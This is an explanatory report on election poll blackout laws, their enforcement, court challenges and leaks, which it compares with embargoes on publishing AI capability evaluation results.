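A poll blackout usually covers the last few days before a vote. Pollsters can normally keep interviewing voters and give the results to private clients, but nobody may publish them. WAPOR and ESOMAR (2023), two international associations of opinion and market researchers, found blackout laws in 46% of the 157 countries they surveyed. Supporters say that blackouts protect voters from wrong or manipulated polls. Critics answer that politicians still read polls that voters can't see.

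### What the laws forbid and who enforces them

France has one of the shorter blackouts. Its *Loi n° 77-808 du 19 juillet 1977* (Commission des sondages, 1977), as later amended, forbids anyone to publish, broadcast or comment on a new electoral poll on the day before a vote or on voting day. In national elections, the ban runs from the start of Saturday until the last polling station in mainland France closes on Sunday. The media may keep showing and discussing an earlier poll if they name the pollster, the outlet that first published it and the date.

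A nine-member commission enforces the law. France's highest administrative, civil and audit courts each elect two of their members to it, and the president and the heads of the two houses of parliament appoint one expert each. Nobody who has taken money from the media or polling companies in the previous three years may serve. Breaking the law can bring a €75,000 fine. The commission can also order a publisher to run a correction and, in the last week before a vote, can require the public broadcasters to air it immediately. A publisher can appeal to the highest administrative court.

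The length of the ban varies widely between countries. *Freedom to Conduct Opinion Polls* (Frankovic, Johnson and Stavrakantonaki, 2018) lists the number of blackout days in more than 100 countries as of 2017. The best comparison of the wording and penalties of older laws is *Laws and Regulations Restricting the Publication of Electoral Opinion Polls* (2003) by OSCE/ODIHR, a European body that monitors elections.

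| Country | When nobody may publish polls | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| France | The day before the vote and voting day | 2026 |
| Spain | The last 5 days | 2017 |
| Italy | The last 15 days under a law of 2000 (14 in the 2017 survey) | 2017 |
| Singapore | The whole campaign under a law of 2001 (14 days in the 2017 survey) | 2017 |
| Colombia | Until three months before candidate registration closes | 2025 |

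Of these laws, Singapore's had the harshest penalty in 2003, with up to 12 months in prison for publishing a poll during the campaign. Some bans are much narrower, such as Montenegro's 1998 law, which applied only to publicly owned media.

Unlike the other laws, Colombia's applies its main restriction early in the electoral cycle. Congress passed the law in July 2025, and it silences polling for most of the cycle, according to Research World's *Opinion Polls in Colombia Under Threat*. Haerpfer (2025), in *Letter from WAPOR President (October 2025)*, objects that polling firms must also give the electoral authority their completed questionnaires, recordings and respondents' phone numbers, which officials could use to pressure independent researchers.

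*Proposition de loi visant à renforcer l’encadrement de l’usage* (Léaument, Panot and colleagues, 2026), a French bill from April 2026, would forbid polls of voting intentions until the deadline for candidates to register has passed, so the public couldn't see who was popular while parties were still choosing their candidates. It would also forbid polls about the second round of an election before the first-round results are out.

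Some governments go beyond fines and make arrests. Frankovic and Jodice (2024), in *Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World*, report arrests for conducting polls in 19 countries and for reporting them in 16. A government body is responsible for controlling how pollsters work in 36% of countries overall and 53% of those in Latin America.

### How common are blackouts?

WAPOR has surveyed experts about these laws since 1984, usually together with ESOMAR. Frankovic and Jodice give the series as follows.

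| Survey | Countries | With a blackout | With no election polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 45 | 20% | 7% |
| 1992 | 65 | 29% | 14% |
| 1996 | 78 | 27% | 12% |
| 2002 | 66 | 45% | 3% |
| 2012 | 85 | 46% | 5% |
| 2017 | 133 | 55% | 5% |
| 2023 | 157 | 45% | 13% |

The surveys are not reliable evidence that blackouts more than doubled and then declined, because they cover different countries and the 2023 sample is more than three times as large as the first. The share of countries with a blackout rose from 27% in 1996 to 45% in 2002, but much of that rise must have come from the change in the sample. Among countries that took part both times, Frankovic and colleagues found that 15 had eased their restrictions and only nine had tightened them.

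The evidence for an increase after 2012 is stronger. Of the countries in both the 2012 and 2017 surveys, 23 reported a longer blackout and 14 a shorter one, and 16 that had no blackout in 2012 had one in 2017. More than half of the increases were only a day or two.

The fall in blackouts between 2017 and 2023 is less encouraging than it looks, because the share of countries that had election polls and no blackout barely changed, from 33% to 34%. Countries with no election polls at all don't count as having a blackout, and their share grew from 5% to at least 13%.

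The published figures are also inconsistent. Other slides in the same presentation give 49 countries for the first survey, 60% with blackouts in 2017, and 46% with blackouts and 15% without election polls in 2023. The 2017 figure is higher because it includes countries where the expert knew of a blackout but not its length. The other differences are too small to matter much. A larger weakness is that the 2023 survey relied on 200 experts for 157 countries, so most entries depend on one or two people.

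Frankovic and Jodice expected the next survey in 2026. In mid-2026, WAPOR's website still listed the 2023 report as the latest, and no newer one seems to have appeared by early December.

Blackouts are most common and longest in Latin America, where 79% of countries had one in the 2023 survey and half of those lasted a week or more. Europe came second with 65%, but fewer than one in five of its blackouts lasted that long. According to ESOMAR's *The Freedom to Conduct and Publish Opinion Polls* (2022), half of European blackouts last only two or three days. Germany, Sweden, Britain and the United States had none in 2017. The share of countries with no election polls at all is highest in West Asia and North Africa (39%) and Asia and the Pacific (29%).

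Very long blackouts are rare. The median in 2017 was five days, but Cameroon reported 90 and Tunisia 150. Six countries in the 2023 survey had blackouts of 30 days or more.

### The official reasons

Claire Durand, then WAPOR's president, wrote in a foreword to the 2017 survey that two fears drove many of the early laws. One was the "bandwagon effect", in which uninformed voters support whoever is ahead. The other was that someone would publish a fake poll to influence the vote. OSCE/ODIHR adds that pollsters can manipulate even a real poll through its questions, sample and timing.

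Honest polls can be wrong too. Léaument and colleagues point out that nearly all polls before France's 2024 parliamentary election predicted a victory for the far-right National Rally, but the left-wing New Popular Front came first. In the 2022 presidential election, they say, polls underestimated the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon by five points on average. The bill's sponsors belong to Mélenchon's party, so they have an interest, but the concern is reasonable because a voter who thinks a candidate has no chance may stay at home or vote for someone else.

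However, such errors are a weak argument for a short blackout, because a wrong poll published on Friday can still mislead people on Sunday, when the law forbids publishing a better one. The errors are a stronger argument for making pollsters explain their work. France already requires pollsters to file their methods with the commission, which publishes them online. The bill would add raw data to these filings and require results to appear as ranges.

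Time for rebuttal is a better reason for a short ban. If a misleading poll comes out on the evening before a vote, neither a rival party nor a regulator has time to answer it. A blackout of a day or two gives them that time, provided they may still criticise the earlier poll, as French law allows. A two-week ban is much harder to defend for this reason, because checking a poll and publishing a correction shouldn't take that long.

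Some supporters also want voters to have a period of calm in which to make up their minds. The French bill refers to the "serenity" of elections, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, mentions "days of reflection" in its advice on election coverage. It is hard to test whether blackouts achieve this aim, and a ban on new polls does little to create calm if rallies, advertising and online arguments continue.

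None of these reasons implies a particular number of days, so the lengths of the blackouts look fairly arbitrary. Between 2012 and 2017, Greece and Ukraine cut their blackouts from 15 days to one, while El Salvador extended its blackout from one day to 15. Guatemala has since cut its blackout from 15 days to 36 hours, according to Latinoamérica21. France's ban lasted a week until 2002, when parliament shortened it after a court ruling. Researchers have since tried to measure how much polls and poll bans influence voters, but these legislatures could hardly all have been following the same evidence when they changed their laws in opposite directions.

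### Who benefits from a blackout?

Critics say blackouts serve the people who already hold power. Research World's *Why free access to electoral polls is critical?* argues that their real result is an imbalance of information, since elites still receive private polls until the last minute. A party that knows it is losing a region can send its leader there, while voters in that region don't know the race is close. Durand makes a similar point and adds that rumours, including some about polls, tend to replace the missing results.

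The evidence that blackouts favour incumbents in particular is weaker, so it is safer to say that they favour insiders. Frankovic and colleagues note that long blackouts often occur where the government also controls polling in other ways. Carballo, Chung and Johnson's *Freedom to Publish Public Opinion Research* describes how government forces in Ecuador arrested two employees of a polling company in April 2017, apparently because of its exit polls (surveys of people who have just voted). That case shows why a government shouldn't have too much power over pollsters, but it didn't involve a blackout. Opposition parties with enough money can also buy private polls, and the sponsors of the French bill are in opposition.

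Blackouts can also make a result harder to accept or explain. Honduras had a 30-day blackout before its 2017 election, which was followed by accusations of fraud from both sides and violent protests. Frankovic and colleagues argue that late polls could have warned the public how close the result would be, though people who suspect fraud in an official count may not trust a poll either. In Chile, polls in 2017 had put the candidate who finished third far behind, and people accused pollsters of political bias. Because of a 15-day blackout, the public couldn't tell whether the polls had been wrong or voters had changed their minds.

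WAPOR and ESOMAR represent people who earn their living from polls, and they sometimes claim more in their campaigning than their data support. ESOMAR's magazine, Research World, objected to Colombia's law and said that most countries in the region impose only "brief embargoes". But ESOMAR's own survey found that Latin America's embargoes are on average the longest in the world, with a median of seven days.

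### How polls compare with capability evaluations

A poll blackout can end when voting stops, because polls can no longer influence the result. A model's ability to hack doesn't end on a known day, so an embargo on evaluation results needs to be tied to another event, such as the release of a software patch or of the model itself. Without an end date, an embargo can easily become indefinite, as CAISI's pause on reports about American models did.

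The feared harm also differs. People mostly worry that late polls are wrong or that voters trust them too much, and a fuller account of the method helps with both problems. With an evaluation, the concern is that the result is right and an attacker will use it, so more detail about the method can add to the danger. The closest parallel is the bandwagon effect, which an accurate poll could also cause.

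A blackout also withholds polls from the voters it is meant to protect. An evaluation embargo, by contrast, is aimed at a small number of attackers, but it also withholds the results from hospitals, customers and legislators. To be worthwhile, it has to hinder the attackers more than it hinders everyone else.

The public loses less information from a short poll blackout than from an embargo on a new model's evaluation results. French voters on election Sunday still have polls from two days earlier, and opinion has probably not changed much since. During an embargo, the latest public results describe an older and usually weaker model. The difference in performance can be large, as it was between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network.

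People in other countries can undermine both poll blackouts and secrecy about evaluation results. A foreign newspaper can publish a French poll, and the 2026 bill would extend the law to French media that report polls published abroad. AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra even though CAISI was silent about new American models. An evaluation of an unreleased model is easier to keep secret, because outsiders need the developer's permission to repeat it. Even after release, a good test may be hard to copy, because a realistic simulated network like AISI's takes months to build.

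Poll blackouts do have the clear advantage of being more transparent than current practice in AI. The French law is public, its dates are known in advance, it applies to everyone, and a publisher can challenge the commission's decisions. Outsiders can't read the rules behind CAISI's halt or many private evaluators' confidentiality agreements.

Poll blackouts and embargoes on evaluation results both leave insiders with information the public doesn't have. Parties and paying clients can use unpublished polls to win votes, but can't do anything with them on the voters' behalf. The insiders in an evaluation include the developer, which may be able to strengthen the model's safeguards before attackers learn of a weakness. That is a better reason for a head start than any party has, but only if the developer uses the time to fix something. The developer is also selling the model, and may prefer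 that its customers never hear about the weakness.

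## How have courts ruled on poll blackouts, and would their reasoning reach AI evaluations?

Courts in many countries have struck down poll blackouts, usually because the government couldn't show that it needed to ban publication of every poll for so long. Other courts have upheld them, including a few that lasted 15 days. A law that stopped AI evaluators from publishing their results would face similar objections in Europe and stronger ones in the United States. But most of the current secrecy comes from government agencies withholding their own results and from contracts between developers and evaluators, and free-speech law rarely limits either.

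### The proportionality test

Many of these courts used a proportionality test, in which the government has to justify a limit on a right in several steps. Suppose a town bans all street posters because they distract drivers. The town must first show that its aim, road safety, is important enough to limit speech. It must then show that the ban serves this aim, because posters do distract drivers. Next, it must show that nothing milder would work about as well. The town would probably fail this step, because it could have banned posters only at busy junctions. If it passed, the court would weigh the benefits of the ban against the harm to speech.

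Canada's version of the test comes from *R. v. Oakes* (1986). In Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on expression only if they are "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed purpose, such as public safety, preventing crime or protecting other people's rights. In the poll cases, judges disagreed most about milder alternatives and about how much evidence the government needed.

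### Canada's three-day ban

Canadian law used to forbid publishing opinion polls in the last three days of a federal election campaign. Two newspaper companies challenged the ban and lost in two Ontario courts, but won five to three at the Supreme Court of Canada in *Thomson Newspapers Co. et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1998).

Bredt and Finley (2008) explain in *R. v. Bryan* that the majority accepted one of the government's aims. It found that preventing misleading polls from appearing too late for anyone to answer them was important enough to justify some limit on speech, but that giving voters a rest from polls was not.

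The link between the ban and that aim was weak. Critics were supposed to use the three days to examine the latest polls, but the law didn't make pollsters publish their methods, so critics might have had little to examine.

The government also had little evidence of harm, and it showed no case in which voters had misunderstood how accurate a poll was. It asked the court to accept a "reasoned apprehension of harm", a sensible fear without proof. Canadian courts had accepted this in cases about hate speech and obscenity, where the harm is hard to measure and the speech can undermine some people's equal place in society. Justice Michel Bastarache, writing for the majority, refused to extend it to polls. He reasoned that voters are not a vulnerable group and see so many polls that they will probably notice one that is badly wrong. He wrote that upholding the ban for the sake of a few confused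 people would treat the whole public like "the most unobservant and naive among us" (quoted in Cameron 1999, *Horse race of another kind*).

The ban failed mainly because Parliament could have used a milder rule, requiring pollsters to disclose their methods, and the government never explained why it hadn't tried that. The ban blocked accurate polls along with bad ones, and it did nothing to help voters judge a misleading poll published earlier in the week. The majority concluded that the ban seriously harmed free expression and that its benefits were doubtful.

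Justice Charles Gonthier, in dissent, argued that people can normally answer bad information with better information, but that in the last days of a campaign a correction may not arrive until after the vote, when it is useless. In his view a short ban helped voters find the truth, and Parliament needed only a reasonable basis for choosing three days. Cameron, who welcomed the result, thinks the dissent was stronger on precedent, because the court had recently accepted strict controls on referendum campaigns.

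In 2000 Parliament adopted the milder rule that the majority had suggested. It required publishers of a new poll to state details such as who paid for it, the sample size and the margin of error, and it banned publishing new polls only on election day.

### The ban on early election results

During the 2000 federal election, Paul Bryan posted results from 32 districts in Atlantic Canada on a website while people further west were still voting. This was an offence, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *R. v. Bryan* (2007).

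Bastarache again wrote the main opinion, but this time sided with the government. He accepted "informational equality" as an important aim, meaning some voters shouldn't have general access to information that others lacked when they voted. The ban lasted only two or three hours, on one day, and affected only late voters.

The evidence was little better than in the poll case. A political scientist testified that early results could affect turnout and voting, but he relied on American elections, in which western voters may already know the likely winner. In Canada, voting hours were staggered, so western voters could have learned at most 11% of the results. The government also cited a 2005 survey in which 70% of Canadians said people shouldn't know other provinces' results before their own polls closed. The dissenting judges noted that nobody had told respondents about the staggered hours.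 A royal commission had also concluded that releasing the Atlantic results alone would not be a major problem.

The majority reasoned that a loss of public confidence is hard to measure, so logic and some social science were enough. Bredt and Finley object that this makes it too easy to restrict political speech. They have a good point, since a government could make the same argument about almost any fear about elections. The ruling is easier to defend because so short a delay did the public very little harm.

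The dissenting judges also thought modern telecommunications had made the ban obsolete, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. Parliament repealed the ban in 2014.

### France changes its mind

On 26 May 1997, between the two rounds of a French parliamentary election, *Le Parisien* published a poll and commentary on what voters had meant by their first-round choices. At the time, French law banned publishing polls in the week before each round, so the polling commission complained and prosecutors charged the paper's publisher. A Paris appeal court accepted the ban, reasoning that voters should be able to reflect freely in the last days before a vote.

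On 4 September 2001, France's highest court for criminal cases overruled it. The Cour de cassation (2001) held that the ban wasn't necessary to protect any of the interests listed in Article 10. It gave almost no further explanation and didn't consider whether a shorter ban would be acceptable. *French Regulations on Publishing Opinion Polls Incompatible with Article 10* (Blocman, 2001) calls the decision a "remarkable volte face". The same court had upheld the ban in 1996, and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, had done so in 1995 and 1999. In 1999 the Conseil d'État reasoned much as Gonthier did, that a poll might misjudge the candidates' chances when it was too late for anyone to correct it.

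After the ruling, courts could no longer punish anyone for publishing a poll, even on election day. The government feared that a late poll could lead a judge to annul a close election. Its bill, *Projet de loi modifiant la loi n° 77-808 du 19 juillet 1977* (Assemblée nationale, 2002), shortened the ban to election day and the day before, and parliament passed the law that February. The bill also banned publishing older polls during that period, but newspapers already on sale and data already online could stay available.

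The French government treated the decision as an objection to the ban's length, although the court had not mentioned length. A one-day ban was a reasonable compromise, but the ruling doesn't show that it is lawful.

### Slovakia's 50 days

In late 2019, with an election due on 29 February 2020, the Slovak parliament extended the country's poll blackout from 14 days to 50 by amending a bill about another part of election law. President Zuzana Čaputová vetoed the change, but parliament overrode her (Drugda, *50-day Silence Period on Publication of Opinion Polls Before Election in Slovakia*, 2019). She then went to the Constitutional Court, which suspended the extension on 18 December. The 14-day ban applied to the election instead (The Slovak Spectator, *50-day moratorium will not apply in the upcoming election*, 2019).

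The court issued its final decision on 26 May 2021 (Ústavný súd Slovenskej republiky, *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky*, 2021). Legislators had said they wanted to protect voters from misinformation. The court rejected that aim as paternalistic and found no constitutional right to such protection. But it identified another aim it considered legitimate, which was to let people make up their minds without a last-minute poll that might prove false. For example, a false poll might show a small party suddenly reaching the 5% of votes it needs to enter parliament, and people might switch to that party and waste their votes.

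The court found that this aim didn't justify a 50-day ban. Parliament had offered no study or explanation for making the ban three and a half times as long, and the new ban would have covered about 45% of the campaign. The court added that voters without recent polls might be more surprised by the result and less willing to accept it.

The court also found no other country with a ban of 50 days or more. That was probably wrong, since the 2017 survey by Frankovic and colleagues lists longer bans in Cameroon and Tunisia. This hardly matters, because a longer ban abroad wouldn't have explained why Slovakia needed one.

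The court rejected several of Čaputová's other arguments. It agreed that the amendment was too loosely related to the bill it was attached to, but didn't think this breach of parliament's rules was serious enough to make the law unconstitutional. It also found no violation of the constitution's article on free political competition. Čaputová called the ban censorship, but the court answered that the ban was temporary and that pollsters could keep polling. She also said it was unfair because parties would still see private polls. The court replied that the ban on publishing applied to everyone.

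The ruling restored the 14-day ban, which Čaputová hadn't challenged. One judge, Rastislav Kaššák, disagreed with that part of the decision and with all of the majority's reasoning in *Odlišné stanovisko sudcu Rastislava Kaššáka* (2021). The court had required parliament to justify the extra 36 days but not the first 14.

### Which blackouts survived?

The Philippine Supreme Court decided *Social Weather Stations v. Commission on Elections* in May 2001, days before a national election. The law banned publishing surveys about national candidates for 15 days before the vote and about local candidates for seven. The court called this a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication. It objected that newspaper columnists could still speculate about who was winning while pollsters couldn't publish survey results. It also found that the election commission could act against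 misleading surveys without banning all of them.

Slovakia's Constitutional Court collected many similar rulings from other countries, and Drugda describes two from Hungary. The table combines these rulings with the cases above.

| Court | Year | Length of ban | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 1993 | 30 days | Struck down | So long that it resembled censorship |
| France, Conseil d'État | 1995, 1999 | 1 week | Upheld | No time to correct a late error |
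| Bulgaria | 1997 | 14 days, or 7 in local elections | Struck down | Unfair balance between rights, though a ban on election day was acceptable |
| Canada | 1998 | 3 days | Struck down | Little evidence and a milder alternative |
| Philippines | 2001 | 15 days, or 7 for local candidates | Struck down | Suppressed a whole class of speech |
| France, Cour de cassation | 2001 | 1 week | Struck down | Not necessary |
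| Paraguay | 2002 | 15 days | Struck down | Invaded the core of free expression |
| Argentina | 2005 | 48 hours | Upheld | Short, with months of polls beforehand |
| Brazil | 2006 | 15 days | Struck down | Conflicted with the right to information |
| Paraguay | 2007 | 15 days | Upheld | Within the legislature's discretion |
| Hungary | 2007, 2013 | 8 days, then 6 | Struck down | Too long |
| Slovenia | 2011 | 7 days | Struck down | Legislature should first have considered regulating how polls are reported |
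| Chile | 2016 | 15 days | Upheld | No other law controlled the quality of polls |
| Guatemala | 2019 | 15 days, up from 36 hours | Struck down | No debate or study showing a need |
| Slovakia | 2021 | 50 days, up from 14 | Struck down | No reason for the extra length |

Longer bans were more likely to fail, but length doesn't explain all the results. Courts struck down Canada's three-day ban but upheld the 15-day bans in Chile and Paraguay. The more important difference is how closely each court examined whether the ban was necessary. The Chilean court checked that the ban had a legitimate aim and left the core of free expression intact, but did not seriously ask whether 15 days was longer than the aim required. In 2007, Paraguay's court relied on the legislature's discretion and on the existence of similar laws in nearby countries.

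None of the governments seems to have had strong evidence that late polls harm voters, so the outcome often depended on whether the court required such evidence or deferred to the legislature.

Courts also drew opposite conclusions from a lack of rules on pollsters' methods. Chile's court treated it as the decisive reason to allow the ban, while courts in Canada and Slovenia treated it as a reason for the legislature to try such rules first. The Canadian and Slovenian approach is better, because a disclosure rule helps voters judge polls throughout the campaign, while a blackout only removes the last ones.

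The table is a poor guide to how a typical blackout would fare in court. It contains only bans that came before a court, and many countries have bans that nobody has successfully challenged.

### A ban on publishing AI results

If a government banned anyone from publishing a dangerous capability result for 60 days after a model's release, a European court would probably accept the aim. Article 10 lists preventing serious crime among its purposes, and that matters more than protecting voters from a bad poll.

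Evidence would be harder to find. No well-documented case links a published evaluation to an attack, so the government would have to ask the court to accept a reasoned fear of harm, as in *Bryan*. It would have a stronger case for that leniency than Canada did, because a biological attack could kill many people and waiting for proof could be disastrous. But a reasonable fear about publishing transcripts or attack techniques would not justify withholding every score.

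The ban would be most vulnerable to the argument that milder restrictions were available. It would block reassuring results along with alarming ones, and safe summaries along with dangerous instructions, much as Canada's ban blocked accurate polls. A judge would ask why the government hadn't restricted only the hazardous details. The Philippine court's objection would apply too, since developers could still advertise a model's skill while independent evaluators had to keep quiet about their tests.

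Bastarache's trust in sensible voters would carry less weight here, because the worry is that attackers will interpret the results correctly.

European law allows some prior restraints, but in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991) the European Court of Human Rights said they need "the most careful scrutiny", partly because news is perishable and even a short delay can destroy its value. The case concerned court orders that stopped British newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's memoir of his time in the security service. The European Court accepted the orders until July 1987 but not afterwards, because by then the book was on sale in the United States. An embargo on AI results could likewise become unlawful before it expired if someone published the same findings elsewhere.

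American courts don't use the proportionality test, but a publication ban would be at least as hard to defend there. The First Amendment creates a heavy presumption against prior restraints. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't overcome that presumption. A law that fined evaluators after publication would also be hard to defend. Courts normally require a law that singles out speech by its subject to serve a compelling interest and to be narrowly tailored to it. A ban on publishing any dangerous capability result would probably be too broad to meet the narrow tailoring requirement.

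### The hydrogen bomb article

The nearest American precedent on dangerous technical information is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews and had no access to classified documents. Even so, the government argued that the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists, no matter who works it out.

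In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against the article. He accepted that it wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes great resources and expertise, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. He also noted that the Act expressly authorised injunctions, whereas no such law had applied to the Pentagon Papers.

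The magazine appealed, but before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the day after the letter appeared in September, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue. The injunction had lasted about six months, and no country is known to have built a bomb because of the article.

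*Progressive* is a weak precedent because it was one trial judge's preliminary decision, and no higher court approved it. Judge Warren also relied on a statute written for nuclear secrets, and the United States has no similar law that makes all AI evaluation results secret from the start. Officials can classify the government's own cyber benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 and punish people with security clearances who reveal them, but an independent researcher who tests a downloaded open-weight model is in a very different position.

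Warren's reasoning would be most useful to a government trying to stop publication of a detailed method for making a pathogen. Like Morland's article, such a method could shorten the work of someone who wanted to cause mass deaths. But no one could learn how to carry out an attack from a statement that a model completed 12 of 12 simulated attacks. A judge could therefore follow *Progressive* and still allow evaluators to publish nearly all of their scores and risk judgements.

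### When the government keeps its own results

CAISI's halt stopped a government agency from publishing its own work. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to silence other people, but it doesn't give the public a general right to see government information, as the Supreme Court's main opinion in *Houchins v. KQED* (1978) explained. People seeking the administration's testing framework therefore sued under the Freedom of Information Act. CAISI's scientists couldn't easily object either, because *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

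Publishing results only for Chinese models doesn't change this. A government may generally choose which of its own findings to announce, even if the choice is politically convenient.

The position would be different if officials pressured private evaluators. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. If officials threatened to punish a developer unless its outside evaluator stayed silent, the evaluator could have a First Amendment claim even though no law had banned its report.

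In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 can sometimes require a state to release information. The request must generally serve public debate, come from someone with a watchdog role, such as a journalist or campaign group, and concern information that is ready and available. A finished evaluation by a European government institute might qualify, but the government could still justify withholding hazardous parts.

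### Embargoes by contract

If a private evaluator agrees to delay its report in return for early access to a model, the First Amendment usually doesn't apply to the agreement. Developers are private companies, and courts generally enforce promises of confidentiality. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't stop a man from suing newspapers that named him as a source after promising not to. An evaluator that signed a 60-day embargo and published on day 10 could face a similar claim.

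This gives developers a power that the government lacks. Congress would struggle to justify a 60-day ban on publishing all evaluation results, but a developer can get an evaluator to agree to one when the evaluator has no other way to test an unreleased model. The developer doesn't have to show evidence of harm or consider milder alternatives.

Governments can also impose secrecy by contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his profits from a book he published without the agency's review, although the government didn't claim the book revealed classified information. A private evaluator that accepted similar terms in exchange for government work could lose much of its freedom to publish. European courts also enforce confidentiality agreements, but they must take Article 10 into account when someone breaks one to reveal a matter of serious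 public interest.

### A duty to publish

Laws such as SB 53 make developers speak, which can also raise a First Amendment problem. American courts are fairly tolerant of rules requiring businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, but much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

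A developer could cite that decision to challenge a duty to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, since such an assessment is partly opinion. California could answer that it only requires a summary of work the company has already done, on a subject closely tied to public safety. That is a good answer, but it might not succeed. A law that required developers to publish test scores, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use would be easier to defend, because those are facts.

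In Europe, the free-speech objection to a duty to publish is weaker. Developers would more likely argue that the duty exposed trade secrets or overburdened their business. Regulators could address much of that objection by allowing narrow redactions.

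## Do embargoed results leak?

Embargoed poll results leak often, usually because foreign publishers can print them or because too many people see them early. An embargo on exit polls in the United States worked better because it covered only a handful of people for a few hours. Results on an unreleased AI model are easier to protect than poll results because outsiders can't repeat the test, but most of that advantage disappears once the developer releases the model.

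### French results from Belgium and Switzerland

France's ban covers projections and early results as well as polls, and lasts until the final polling stations close at 8 pm on election Sunday. In 2012, polling stations in the countryside and smaller towns closed at 6 pm. Pollsters could attend the counts there and project the national result from real votes, as The Local's *Twitter makes mockery of French election laws* (2012) explains. They released the projections to French media under embargo, so some journalists knew roughly who was ahead while people in the big cities were still voting.

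Media in neighbouring countries had no such embargo. Bostock (2012) reports in *Vive L'Election!* that Belgian and Swiss outlets published early estimates in 2007, and that so many French people tried to read them that several newspapers' websites crashed. Before the first round of the 2012 presidential election, the Belgian broadcaster RTBF announced a programme starting at 6:30 pm and promised estimates as soon as it had them. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported similar plans at the Belgian daily *Le Soir* and two Swiss outlets.

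The French polling commission responded with threats, saying that a foreign site broke French law as soon as someone opened it from a French internet address, and that any site linking to the figures would too (International Business Times' *France to punish early poll leaks on websites*). Nine French polling firms also agreed to withhold their figures until 8 pm so that foreign media would have nothing to publish, according to Conflict of Laws' *Can France control the internet?*, and a team of 20 people searched the web for offenders.

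On the night of 22 April, French Twitter users published the figures in code. *Tweeters conspire to skirt French election ban* (The Local, 2012) quotes one post offering "Dutch cheese at 27 euros, Tokai wine at 25 euros". Dutch cheese meant François Hollande, and Tokai, a Hungarian wine, meant Nicolas Sarkozy, whose father came from Hungary. Many of these posts were labelled "Radio Londres", after the wartime broadcasts that sent coded messages to the French Resistance. The official result was 28.6% for Hollande and 27.2% for Sarkozy, so the post had the candidates in the right order and each figure was within about two points.

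The code gave writers an excuse to offer prosecutors, since the fine for publishing early was €75,000. It wasn't meant to hide anything from voters. The Connexion later reported that most of the coded tweets came from journalists' accounts, which suggests that many of the leakers got the figures through their work.

Late that night, prosecutors opened an investigation into Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, and into websites in Belgium, Switzerland and New Zealand, according to *Coded Twitter Messages Get Around French Electoral Results Rules* (2012). They could investigate a few publishers, but it would have been hard to prosecute everyone who shared results on Twitter in code, such as jokes about the price of cheese.

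By the 2017 election, the first polling stations closed an hour later than in 2012, and there were no exit polls. This was a better remedy than prosecution because the later closing halved the time in which the first counts could leak before the official announcement.

Some publishers have broken poll bans openly. In 1997, several French newspapers either printed polls during the week-long ban or told readers where to find them online, according to ARTICLE 19's *Comparative Study of Laws and Regulations* (2003). After the Cour de cassation ruled against that ban in 2001, the French Senate concluded that satellite television and the internet had undermined blackouts. In India, many media organisations ignored a 48-hour ban during the 1999 election. The election commission prosecuted them, but the Supreme Court held that the commission had exceeded its powers. The court also questioned whether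 a ban could work when foreign and online media were available.

### Spanish polls from Andorra and Adelaide

Since 1985, Spain has banned the publication of polls in the last five days before a vote, according to La Marea's *La encuesta ‘prohibida’ de Andorra*. *El Periòdic d'Andorra*, a newspaper in Andorra, between Spain and France, has published polls during that period. ElNacional.cat, a Catalan news site, traces the practice to the Spanish general election of 2008. La Marea reported it again in December 2015, and it continued for the Catalan election of February 2021.

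In July 2023, *El Periódico*, a Barcelona newspaper, published daily polls for that month's Spanish general election on the website of *The Adelaide Review*, a defunct Australian newspaper (InDaily's *Defunct Adelaide newspaper used to skirt Spanish electoral laws* (2023)). Readers in Spain could open the site as easily as a Spanish one, so Spain's ban on publishing polls mostly just changed which website published them.

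These polls were more useful to voters than a coded tweet. Progressive Spain's *Andorra poll* describes one from the last days before a general election, with 908 interviews and a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. Readers could see who had conducted it and how precise it was. Someone who saw only "Dutch cheese at 27 euros" couldn't tell whether the figure came from real votes, came from an exit poll or was made up.

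The method has worked for at least 15 years despite any enforcement in Spain. In Italy, where the ban lasts about two weeks, political websites have published polls as the results of imaginary horse races, with horses standing for parties and times for percentages.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, can also reveal something about private polls. A French trader who won more than $80 million on Polymarket by betting on Donald Trump in 2024 told *The Wall Street Journal* that the bets relied partly on private polls the trader had commissioned. The United States has no polling blackout, but someone could bet on private polls in the same way during one. Large enough bets would move the odds, and voters would learn roughly what the poll had found, though they couldn't be sure because odds also move when a rich supporter bets on a favourite candidate.

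### Who can still buy the results

Parties and companies continue to commission daily polls in the last week of a Spanish campaign, ElNacional.cat noted in 2021, and the parties pay for theirs partly with public money. *El Periódico* defended its Australian polls by saying that they gave citizens the same information as the elites. The French Senate similarly objected that, under the old week-long ban, journalists could let private polls shape their coverage without telling readers the results.

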